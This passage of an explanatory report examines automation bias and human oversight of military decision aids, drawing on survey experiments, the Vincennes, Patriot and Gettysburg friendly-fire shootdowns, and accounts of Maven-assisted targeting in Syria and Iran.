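They interpret this to mean that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little are overconfident in it, and people who know a lot use it about as much as they should. The rise and fall also appears in the raw averages, but the estimate for the most knowledgeable people, in the right-hand column, is unreliable because only 25 of roughly 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

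A lower switching rate doesn't necessarily show better judgement, since it could also mean that people rejected good advice. Horowitz and Kahn provide more direct evidence from participants who had done badly during practice. They counted how often these people corrected a mistake by switching and how often they spoiled a right answer. Among those with little AI background, about half of the switches were corrections, which is no better than switching at random. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent were corrections.

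People who were confident in their own ability were less likely to follow the algorithm's advice. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on its advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. The perfect scorers also paid more attention to how the algorithm was described, switching about 20 per cent of the time when it was described as well tested and 16 per cent when it wasn't. The description made almost no difference to the poor scorers.

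Participants also switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Time pressure may not explain the increase, because the harder rounds had more hidden features as well as less time, and they always came last.

The results are better evidence of what sways people than of how often a watch officer would be fooled. In the practice rounds, the average participant was right 53 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Someone who barely does better than chance has good reason to defer to a system that has "undergone extensive testing", so many of these switches may have been sensible. The advice was also wrong about half the time, far more often than a navy would knowingly tolerate, and participants had no way to find this out.

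The procedure may also have made participants more independent than they would be at a console. They answered before seeing the advice, and the survey reminded them of their answer before they made their final choice, whereas a watch officer usually sees the aid's label as soon as the track appears. The study did not test omissions, since the helper either gave explicit advice or told the participant that none was available.

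### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested whether soldiers behave differently by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of the rounds with advice, compared with 23 per cent for the civilians. The same paper later gives rates of 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, apparently counted differently, but the ratio is similar. By that count, the cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the helper was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The civilians switched about equally often in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Whether the helper was a machine or a human made no significant difference to the cadets.

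Kahn and colleagues also separated good switches from bad ones, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. They counted following wrong advice from the algorithm as automation bias and rejecting right advice as algorithm aversion. The civilians followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of 1,592 trials. That total is about as large as it would be if it included trials in which the advice was right, so the rate among people who received wrong advice was probably higher.

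The paper concludes that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the civilians', and suggests that military education and exposure to AI may be the reason. The cadets did know more about AI, and they were more sceptical of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the civilians clearly agreed.

A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. People who can identify the aircraft themselves have less reason to change their answers, whatever they think of AI. Skill in matching wing shapes to a chart is also weak evidence of how well a person judges a machine. The groups differed in ways unrelated to training, too. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and came from nine countries.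 Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the civilians. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a small course credit.

The cadets' sensitivity to testing is harder to explain away, and it is the most encouraging result in the paper. But if trained officers follow a system more when told it has been thoroughly tested, they will also do so when the claim is false or when the tests covered conditions unlike those the ship faces. The cadets were also students answering a 12-minute survey, which did not reproduce the strain of facing an incoming missile in the fourth hour of a watch.

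### A good record discourages checking

Operators often have only an aid's past performance to judge it by. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Sensible operators can come to trust the same aid too much or too little. If an aid is right 99 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of operators will see no mistake in their first 50 tracks (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), so they will have no experience of it being wrong. About 5 per cent will see a mistake within the first five tracks and may conclude that the aid is unreliable. Both groups are using the evidence they have, but it is too little to judge an error rate of one in a hundred.

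False alarms mainly make people slower to respond to the aid's alarms, while misses mainly make them watch the raw data more closely when the aid is silent. In some experiments, however, false alarms weakened people's trust in both the aid's alarms and its silence.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) tested professionals at a task closer to a watch officer's. With reliable automation, controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner than they did by hand. Imperfect automation significantly reduced their performance and left them more confident about working without it than reliable automation did. Missed conflicts showed a weak tendency to hurt performance more than false alarms. So the controllers noticed that something was wrong with the aid, but this didn't prevent the drop in their performance.

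### Informing or recommending

The form of the help matters as well as its accuracy. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people choose which friendly units should engage which enemy targets. One version of the aid supplied information for the choice, and three others recommended decisions. When the aid was right, people decided faster than without it.

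The difference appeared when the aid was wrong. When the aid was usually reliable, a bad recommendation reduced people's accuracy more than bad information did. When the aid was less reliable, both reduced accuracy. A plausible reason is that someone given only information still has to reach a conclusion, and may notice while doing so that the facts don't fit, whereas someone given a recommendation can skip that work. The simulation had eighteen participants, too few to set policy by, but the result supports the researchers' advice to let users inspect the raw data when nobody can guarantee that the recommendations are reliable.

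Small details of a console can have a similar effect. If approving takes one key but overruling requires opening a menu and typing a reason, a tired officer will approve more often. Reversing this would catch more errors but also slow every correct engagement.

### Who takes the blame?

An officer who expects to answer for the outcome may choose the action that is easiest to defend. Suppose an officer thinks a recommendation has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong. If wrongly following it and wrongly overruling it would be equally harmful, the officer should overrule it. But suppose wrongly overruling a system that the Navy has approved would bring the officer 10 units of blame, while wrongly following it would bring 5, because whoever built and approved the system would share the blame. The expected blame is then 0.4 × 10 = 4 for overruling and 0.6 × 5 = 3 for following, so an officer trying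 to minimise blame follows advice that is probably wrong.

Fear of blame doesn't always lead operators to follow the aid. Kahn and colleagues note that people consistently judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. An officer may therefore feel safer holding fire when the aid recommends firing. If the aid recommends nothing, the same tendency makes the officer more likely to leave a real threat alone. None of the participants in the survey experiments had to answer for a shootdown, so we can't tell from those results how strong these pressures are.

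An operator's temperament also affects whether they accept advice. Saberi (2022), in *The Human Factor in AI Safety*, borrows a division of users into sceptics, who disregard an AI's recommendations, delegators, who hand it their decisions, and interactors, who use it without relying on it entirely. In the review formula, a delegator has c and w both at zero, so the pair performs exactly as well as the aid, while a sceptic performs exactly as well as a person working alone. Saberi therefore argues that an organisation should consider these attitudes when it chooses an aid and assigns staff. For a delegator, a scam filter that misses fewer scams is safer, because the delegator will trust any email it lets through.

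He offers invented office examples and no data. The categories probably aren't stable enough for the staffing idea, because an officer can behave like an interactor on a calm morning and a delegator twenty minutes into a raid. But he is right that a threshold that suits one user can be dangerous for another, and a navy can't set a separate threshold for every officer who uses the console.

### Do explanations cure over-reliance?

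Developers often propose that aids include explanations with their advice, so that operators can recognise when it is wrong. This works when the error is visible in the explanation. For example, if the explanation gives speed as the main reason for labelling a track hostile, and the displayed speed is 900 metres per second for what is plainly a helicopter, the officer will see the radar fault at once.

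An explanation could, however, mislead the officer in the case of the friendly fighter with the dead transponder. It would list the aircraft's high speed, its approach toward the ship and its failure to reply to the challenge. All three are true, and they give the officer good reasons to accept a wrong label. The explanation can't include the broken transponder, which would expose the error, because that fact isn't in the data. A language model's stated reasons may also be made up.

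Kahn and colleagues, citing Romeo and Conti, report that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. According to the same research, the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. This suggests that an explanation helps to the extent that it gives the operator something to check faster than they could redo the whole task. An officer with 25 seconds has time to check a speed against a second radar, but not to work through a page of reasoning.

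A test of an explanation can look successful even when over-reliance has become worse. Suppose an aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and its operator catches half of its errors and overrules 5 per cent of its good advice. Explanations are then added that make all the advice more convincing, so the operator catches only 30 per cent of the errors and overrules only 2 per cent of the good advice. The pair's accuracy rises from 90.5 to 91.2 per cent, because there is much more good advice than bad. But the operator now accepts 7 bad recommendations per hundred instead of 5. If those are the ones that kill people, the explanations have made the ship more dangerous. Tests of explanations therefore need to report separately how often operators accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

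### When the aid hands the problem back

Some systems detect when they can't handle a task and return it to a person. Kroll and Berzins, whose work the Naval Postgraduate School's 2021 project summarises, found that these handovers were a major cause of accidents with automatic controls such as aircraft and car autopilots. The person taking over lacked awareness of the situation. Berzins writes that his team hadn't expected this finding, and that students on the project then found Navy examples.

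An officer who has been accepting a decision aid's labels is in much the same position as a driver who has been watching the road while the car steers itself. If the aid stops while ten tracks are on the screen, and the officer needs 15 seconds to work out what each one is and has been doing, reviewing all ten takes two and a half minutes. The missile in the first example took 50 seconds to arrive, a third of that time.

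The students also identified a problem that develops more slowly. People who supervise automation rarely do the task themselves, so their skills decline. Suppose an aid identifies 199 of every 200 tracks and passes the other one to the officer. At 30 tracks an hour, the officer makes about one unaided identification per eight-hour watch, down from 240 without the aid. That one will tend to be unusually difficult, because the aid handles the easy ones.

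This also makes the officer a worse reviewer, since catching a wrong label takes the same knowledge as choosing a right one. If lack of practice reduces the share of errors caught from 50 to 40 per cent, the accuracy of the pair in the earlier example drops from 90.5 to 89.5 per cent, below that of the aid alone. Nobody on board would notice a drop of one percentage point, and the officer would still approve and reject recommendations as before.

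The project recommended that supervisors use routine operation to practise emergency recovery from a variety of failures, and that designers add early warnings of unusual conditions. A warning would give the supervisor time to study the situation before it became a crisis and let the crew bring its most experienced person to the controls.

Both recommendations assume that the system can detect when it is in a situation it cannot handle. A car's autopilot may detect that it has lost sight of the lane markings, but a classifier that confidently mislabels a new type of drone gives no warning and does not return control to the operator. Berzins lists how to make AI systems give such warnings among the open research questions. Until engineers can answer it, the operator has to be ready to take over from an aid that appears to be working normally.

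## How did past accidents with automated air defence happen?

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003, during the Iraq war, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American warplane. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter that was returning to its aircraft carrier. In each case a highly automated system tracked the aircraft, and people were supposed to prevent mistakes.

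### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. The Airbus was on a scheduled service to Dubai and running 27 minutes late. It flew towards the ship for seven minutes before two of the ship's missiles hit it, killing all 290 people on board.

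The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar, displayed them and controlled the missiles. It also recorded its own data and many of the crew's button presses, so investigators could compare these records with what people remembered. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, shows that the two differed sharply. Distances are in nautical miles.

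| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track at 47 miles and 900 feet, with transponder code 6760 | An operator marks it "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders required for every track from Iran |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | The identification supervisor reads a military code and announces a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-warfare officer reports an Iranian F-14 to the task force, while another officer suggests an airliner |
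| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, reports of a descent reach the captain |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | The captain turns the firing key at five seconds past |

The F-14 report probably began with a badly designed control. To query a transponder, the supervisor selected a track and set a range gate, which limited replies to those from a certain distance. The gate didn't move with the track, and he left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so his equipment could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The equipment displayed code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and he took the code to be the airliner's. Aegis never attached that code to the track, but another crew member then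 typed "F-14" as the track's label on the large screen. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, wrote that this formed "a positive, authoritative identification".

The false descent is harder to explain. A petty officer kept reporting a falling altitude over the ship's internal circuit, although the read-out on his console would have shown a steady climb. Fogarty's team thought stress might have led him to fit the data to the attack he expected, an error their medical advisers called "scenario fulfillment". He or his listeners may also have confused altitude with range. One supervisor remembered seeing 7,800 feet. The aircraft passed that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it was falling into the sea.

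Other crew members were using the correct figures. The ship's radio warnings gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. So people in the same room were reading out rising altitudes shortly before the captain heard that the aircraft was descending.

The captain first learned of the aircraft as a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and equipment off the desks. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but let the aircraft come within 12. Waiting gave him more than a minute longer, but he still had no independent check of the aircraft's altitude or identity.

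Information that might have stopped him was available nearby. The large screens couldn't show altitude, so the crew had to read it from a small display and remember the previous figure to see how it had changed. On USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two operators had concluded that the track was an airliner. They said they told a superior, who didn't recall being told, and their assessment apparently never reached Vincennes. The airliner's pilots were probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency the ship was using to call them, and the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

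Fogarty found no negligence and concluded that the captain had acted prudently given what he was told. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon disciplined nobody but announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

### Did Aegis call the airliner a fighter?

The recorded data contradict some later accounts that Aegis classified the airliner as an F-14. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. The system's rule for automatically marking some tracks as assumed enemies applied to aircraft above 55,000 feet flying faster than 1,150 knots, while Flight 655 was climbing to 14,000 feet at about 380 knots. Fogarty wrote that if the captain had relied on the computers alone, he might not have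 fired.

The case that Aegis held correct data is strong, although the Navy had a motive to clear the system. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that Aegis would be blamed. Investigators also couldn't recover what the captain's console had displayed. But operators on Sides separately saw a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, and the warnings that Vincennes broadcast agree with the tapes.

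The mistaken account of the accident probably persists because it is partly true. The label "F-14" did appear on a screen, and the equipment did display a military code. Human error alone does not fully explain the accident either. The investigators recommended making the range gate follow the selected track and letting the large screens show altitude, which would have been unnecessary if the crew had been the only problem.

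The two accounts offer designers different lessons. If Aegis had misclassified the airliner, this would be a case of automation bias, and the remedy would be a better classifier or a more sceptical crew. If the crew misread correct data, a better classifier would have changed little, and more scepticism towards the computer could have done harm. The air-warfare officer, whose advice the captain relied on, testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had trusted his colleagues' spoken reports over his console.

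The two reviewing officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought they were not decisive, because even without the F-14 label the captain would have faced an unidentified aircraft that had come from a military airfield, was closing on his ship and was ignoring warnings. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crist has the better argument on altitude, since Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. But if Crowe is right, even a flawless reading of the display might not have saved the airliner, and the more important fault would lie in the circumstances, including the order to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. Crist said he would have corrected that order.

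### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assignment to shoot down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Patriot system could run in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

According to a report summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, eight successfully and the ninth probably successfully. They also fired on two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had classified one aircraft, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile and the other, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. In another incident, an American fighter attacked a Patriot battery that, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile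 Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, had been tracking the fighter by mistake.

Allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights during those 30 days, compared with nine missile engagements. The board describes this as 4,000 friendly objects for each enemy one. As in the quiet-patrol example, this ratio makes false alarms a serious problem even for an accurate classifier. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing director quoted in *Patriot Plane Postmortem* (2003), said that almost by definition any aircraft over Iraq was American or British.

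With about 60 Patriot units in the field and 41,000 friendly flights, there were up to 2.5 million pairings of a unit with a friendly flight. The number of actual sightings was lower, since no unit could see every flight. If most of those pairings had been sightings, an error rate below one in a million would have been enough to produce two shootdowns. The record looks much worse as a share of engagements, since nine were against real missiles and two, or nearly one in five of the total, were against allied aircraft.

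The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted transponder system that should have marked the aircraft as friendly performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Radars and command posts shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operators had been trained to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, but the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written from inside the Army's research laboratory, traces the long history of the training problem. Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything it detected would be a threat. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among ordinary aircraft, and the Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode. But in 1991 crews used Patriot against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles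 that left too little time for people to control each step.

Hawley says the Army came home overconfident. In 1992 he tried without success to warn colleagues against relying on automatic mode. After the shootdowns, he found that the Army had trusted the system naively, prepared its crews poorly to supervise it, and failed to see that supervising the system is a different job from operating it. A general asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

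### How a precaution led to the next shootdown

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. They had units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The software could still start an engagement, but no missile would launch until someone made a launcher ready.

Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready, meaning only to prepare to fire. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and Hawley writes that the officer either didn't know this or forgot it in the rush. The first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed the F/A-18.

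The display showed a missile that didn't exist. The officer thought he could order the batteries to get ready and still decide whether to fire, but the safeguard had changed the order's effect, so it now made them fire. He needed to know which mode the batteries were in to understand what his order would do.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged, and the board was judging the evidence with hindsight. The board's public finding and Hawley's account lead to different remedies. Replacing the officer with a more careful one would be enough if he was at fault, but the replacement could make the same mistake if the problem was the procedure.

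### USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg was escorting the carrier USS Harry S. Truman during attacks by the Houthi movement in Yemen. The strike group had just shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. As jets returned to the carrier, the cruiser's crew mistook two of them for Houthi cruise missiles, according to Business Insider's report on the Navy's investigation.

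The ship fired two missiles within about a minute. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) says the first destroyed an F/A-18, whose two crew members ejected, and the second missed another jet. The ship's crew also targeted a third jet but didn't fire. The investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team in the ship's command centre couldn't help him regain it.

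In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little training with the strike group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means that someone who sees a mistake speaks up firmly enough to stop it. On Vincennes, an officer offered backup by calling out that the track might be an airliner. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the warning didn't lead anyone to check.

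The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many factors, some of them systemic, but these don't settle whether Gettysburg's consoles or its crew first marked the jets as missiles. As in the Vincennes case, the lesson for a designer depends on the answer, and that case is a good reason not to guess. It is clearer that the crew needed to recognise their own carrier's returning aircraft and did not, though others in the strike group were expecting them.

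### How does one error reach the weapon?

In a tightly coupled system, each step triggers the next so quickly or directly that people have little chance to interrupt. The shootdown of the F/A-18 over Iraq is the clearest example. A false track had already met the software's conditions for firing, so the only remaining step was to make a launcher ready. The officer did this for a different reason, and the system launched a missile without any further human decision.

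Vincennes looked less tightly coupled. The missiles left 17 seconds after the captain turned the key and took another 21 seconds to reach the airliner. In the last minutes before the launch, one operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar, while the officer responsible for authorising it kept making the wrong entries. These difficulties were an accidental obstacle to the launch, but the software repeatedly prompted the officer to select a weapon and never to check whether the target was climbing.

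The tight coupling was in how information moved between people. The air-warfare officer heard the petty officer shout an altitude and passed it to the captain without looking at his own read-out, and nobody else checked it either. If three people repeat one unchecked reading, the captain may think he has three independent sources.

Gettysburg's crew fired the second missile before discovering the mistake that had led them to fire the first. Both jets were returning to the same ship on the same night, so a crew that misjudged one was likely to misjudge the other.

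A pause helps only if it gives someone time to check new evidence rather than reread the same faulty transponder signal. Tight coupling also has a purpose, because a crew that waits too long may be hit. The captain of the Vincennes had in mind the frigate USS Stark, which an Iraqi aircraft had struck a year earlier.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce accidents however conscientious their operators are. These systems are tightly coupled, and they are complex in the sense that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. Small faults that are harmless alone will sometimes combine, and their effects will spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

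Vincennes fits this description well. Nobody would have designed a training exercise with its exact combination of circumstances: the airliner was late, Iran had moved F-14s to the same airfield a week earlier, the weather carried signals unusually far, an operator did not move the identification system's range gate to follow the airliner, and the captain was occupied with a gunfight.

Perrow's theory also implies that safeguards can backfire, because each one adds a part that can interact with the others. For example, the standby order that commanders gave after the Tornado was shot down removed one way a shootdown could happen but created another within weeks.

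A counterargument is that each accident had specific, correctable faults. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the encrypted transponder after so many poor results in exercises. Because people had seen that fault repeatedly, it was hardly an unforeseeable interaction. In Gettysburg's case, The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials called all four mishaps on the carrier group's deployment preventable.

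Defenders of this view can add that the later accidents differed in detail from the earlier ones. A forgotten range gate misled the crew in 1988, a false missile track and a misunderstood order led to the F/A-18's loss in 2003, and a cruiser crew mistook returning jets for missiles in 2024. If investigators find a fault and engineers remove it, the same accident shouldn't happen again.

This is plausible, but the absence of a repeat is weak evidence. Suppose a certain kind of shootdown happens by chance once every 15 years on average. The probability of a 15-year gap, even if nobody fixes anything, is

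P(no accident) = exp(−15/15) ≈ 0.37

So a useless fix would appear to work for 15 years more than a third of the time. Showing that a fix helped requires evidence that doesn't depend on waiting for deaths, such as how often crews catch the old mistake in realistic exercises.

The two positions are partly compatible. Someone could have prevented each of these accidents, and the armed forces could still expect another from a combination of faults nobody has fixed. The positions differ on which remedy would help most. If Perrow is right, it is loosening the coupling, which gives people a chance to catch faults they didn't predict, whereas if his critics are right, it is repairing known faults. The transponder failures support the critics' view, while the standby order supports Perrow's. The board proposed remedies of both kinds, recommending that the transponder be fixed and that operators have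 more control over the system's main actions.

### What carries over to learned models?

These systems ran mostly on programmed rules, so we can't use the accidents to estimate how often a learned classifier would mislabel an airliner, or to judge whether it would do better than Patriot's software did. Investigators also examined these cases because something went wrong, so the cases provide little evidence about the many engagements in which automation helped a crew.

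Most of the problems that carry over from these accidents to learned models lie outside the classifier. A learned model's output also reaches people through displays, spoken reports and procedures. An officer can attach a correct output to the wrong track, miss a change in altitude because the screen shows only the current number, or give an order without knowing what mode the launcher is in. A more accurate model would not remove any of these problems, nor would it change the unfavourable ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles.

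Rules and learned models differ more in how they handle ambiguity. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle" because they sorted everything into clear-cut categories and handled ambiguous cases badly. A learned model could weigh speed, climb, route and transponder code together, and might well have rated Flight 655 as a likely airliner. But as earlier examples showed, it could also give a confident answer about an aircraft unlike any in its training data.

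Learned models would also make the investigation harder. Fogarty's team finished its report 25 days after the shootdown, partly because the tapes preserved the track data and the rules were written down. Investigators could check that the automatic rule for marking enemies didn't fit the airliner's height or speed. If a learned model had scored the airliner as hostile, the tapes could show that score, and investigators could rerun the model with a different altitude to see how the score changed, but they would have no written rule to compare with the aircraft's flight.

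Repairs to a trained model are also harder to contain than repairs to a rule. An engineer who changes a speed limit in a rule can usually list the tracks affected, but retraining a model to recognise late-running airliners may also change how it scores drones or cruise missiles. The Patriot commanders knew exactly what the one setting they had changed was, and still didn't foresee how it would alter the effect of an ordinary order.

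## What has the use of AI in recent wars shown about these risks?

Fogarty's team had the ship's tapes and published its findings. Outsiders have much less evidence about the aids used in recent wars. Most accounts come from journalists, and many of the people they interviewed stayed anonymous, so it matters who makes each claim. Others can test the reasons given in a published official finding, and a named witness can be questioned again. An unnamed official may know more, but readers can't tell what that person saw or stands to gain. Some widely repeated claims are only inferences from dates and totals.

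### Maven's pace

According to the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, but neither figure comes from a published test. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports her figures but doesn't define "process", which could mean anything from summarising the files on a target to matching it with a weapon.

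At 5,000 targets a day, Maven would handle one every 17 seconds. If each check took one person ten minutes, the job would require 104 people working eight-hour shifts, compared with 21 for 1,000 targets. A force that adds the language model without adding people to do the checks has to check each target faster or leave some unchecked. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that Manson says the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding, and that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

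American forces struck far fewer than 5,000 targets a day in Iran. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By early April the total had passed 12,000, or about 300 a day. Manson told Hendrix that the first day's total was not necessarily the result of AI, and it was within what Maven could reportedly process before language models were added. The command says that AI cut some tasks from days or hours to as little as seconds, but that statement doesn't cover how long anyone spent approving a strike.

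Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who started out sceptical of the software and later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. This is one unnamed soldier's experience, retold by a journalist. It resembles the over-reliance that psychologists found in experiments, but we can't tell from it whether any of the accepted targets were wrong. More worryingly, he had little idea why the software had picked them, so he would have had trouble spotting a wrong one.

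The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven's image analysis, planned to start sending commanders intelligence reports produced entirely by software in June 2026. The agency does not appear to have publicly confirmed that it has started sending them, so the plan is not yet evidence of how well such reports work.

### A correct detection in Barisha

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven was roughly 60 per cent accurate, an improvement on its first models, which entered service in about 2017. Manson's book puts the accuracy of those models below 30 per cent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an article in The Intercept. None of these figures describes the models that Central Command used in Iran.

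The same "accuracy" figure can also describe different faults. A detector might be called 10 per cent accurate because it finds only 10 of 100 vehicles, with no false alarms, or because it finds all 100 but also flags 900 rocks. The first detector would help analysts little, while the second would give them nine false alarms to rule out for every real vehicle.

Even when an AI system detects a vehicle correctly, its users can kill the wrong people. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, Barakat and two friends were riding home from work at an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat lost his right arm and both friends died.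 The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

Barakat is a named witness to the attack, but he couldn't have known what prompted it. The claim that Maven played a part comes from Manson's book. If her account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, as it was built to do, and a test of vehicle detection would have counted this as a success. But it could not determine that the men inside were farm workers.

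### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives a toll of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.

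Bloomberg's account relies heavily on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They described a series of missed chances to prevent the strike.

| When | What happened | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | Walls and entrances separate the school from the Revolutionary Guard naval base beside it | Satellite images that outsiders have analysed |
| 2018 | A soccer pitch and play markings are visible from above | Satellite images |
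| 2019 | An analyst records the changes in a system that isn't connected to the main targeting database | Unnamed officials |
| Before the war | Staff enter the site in Maven as a Guard facility, and it emerges as a recommended first-day target | Unnamed officials |
| Before the war | Work on target lists that used to take hours takes several minutes | Unnamed officials |
| Before the strike | Nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm team, cut from ten people to one, reviews the site | Unnamed officials |

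The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on satellite pictures about seven years old, which did not show the school. But commercial pictures from 2018 show the pitch and the markings, so a picture from 2019 should have shown them too. The officials' pictures may have been older or less sharp, or the reviewers may have failed to recognise a playground, a mistake that newer pictures would not have prevented.

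### Old records or weak checking?

Three weeks after the strike, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts, saying they had missed changes in the images and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. Reuters found the school in a list of Iranian businesses. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than the people who maintain target lists. He adds that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas Minab was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years.

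Six months later, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven. The personnel had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials didn't know why. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

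These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The wrong classification was in the database before Maven received it, and neither account says that the software created the error. The old record explains why the school was on the list, but not why everyone who handled the list left it there. Albergotti's own sources describe a last human review, 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who noticed something odd could ask for software to compare old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone did, and a reviewer who believed that Maven had already checked for outdated records would have had less reason to ask.

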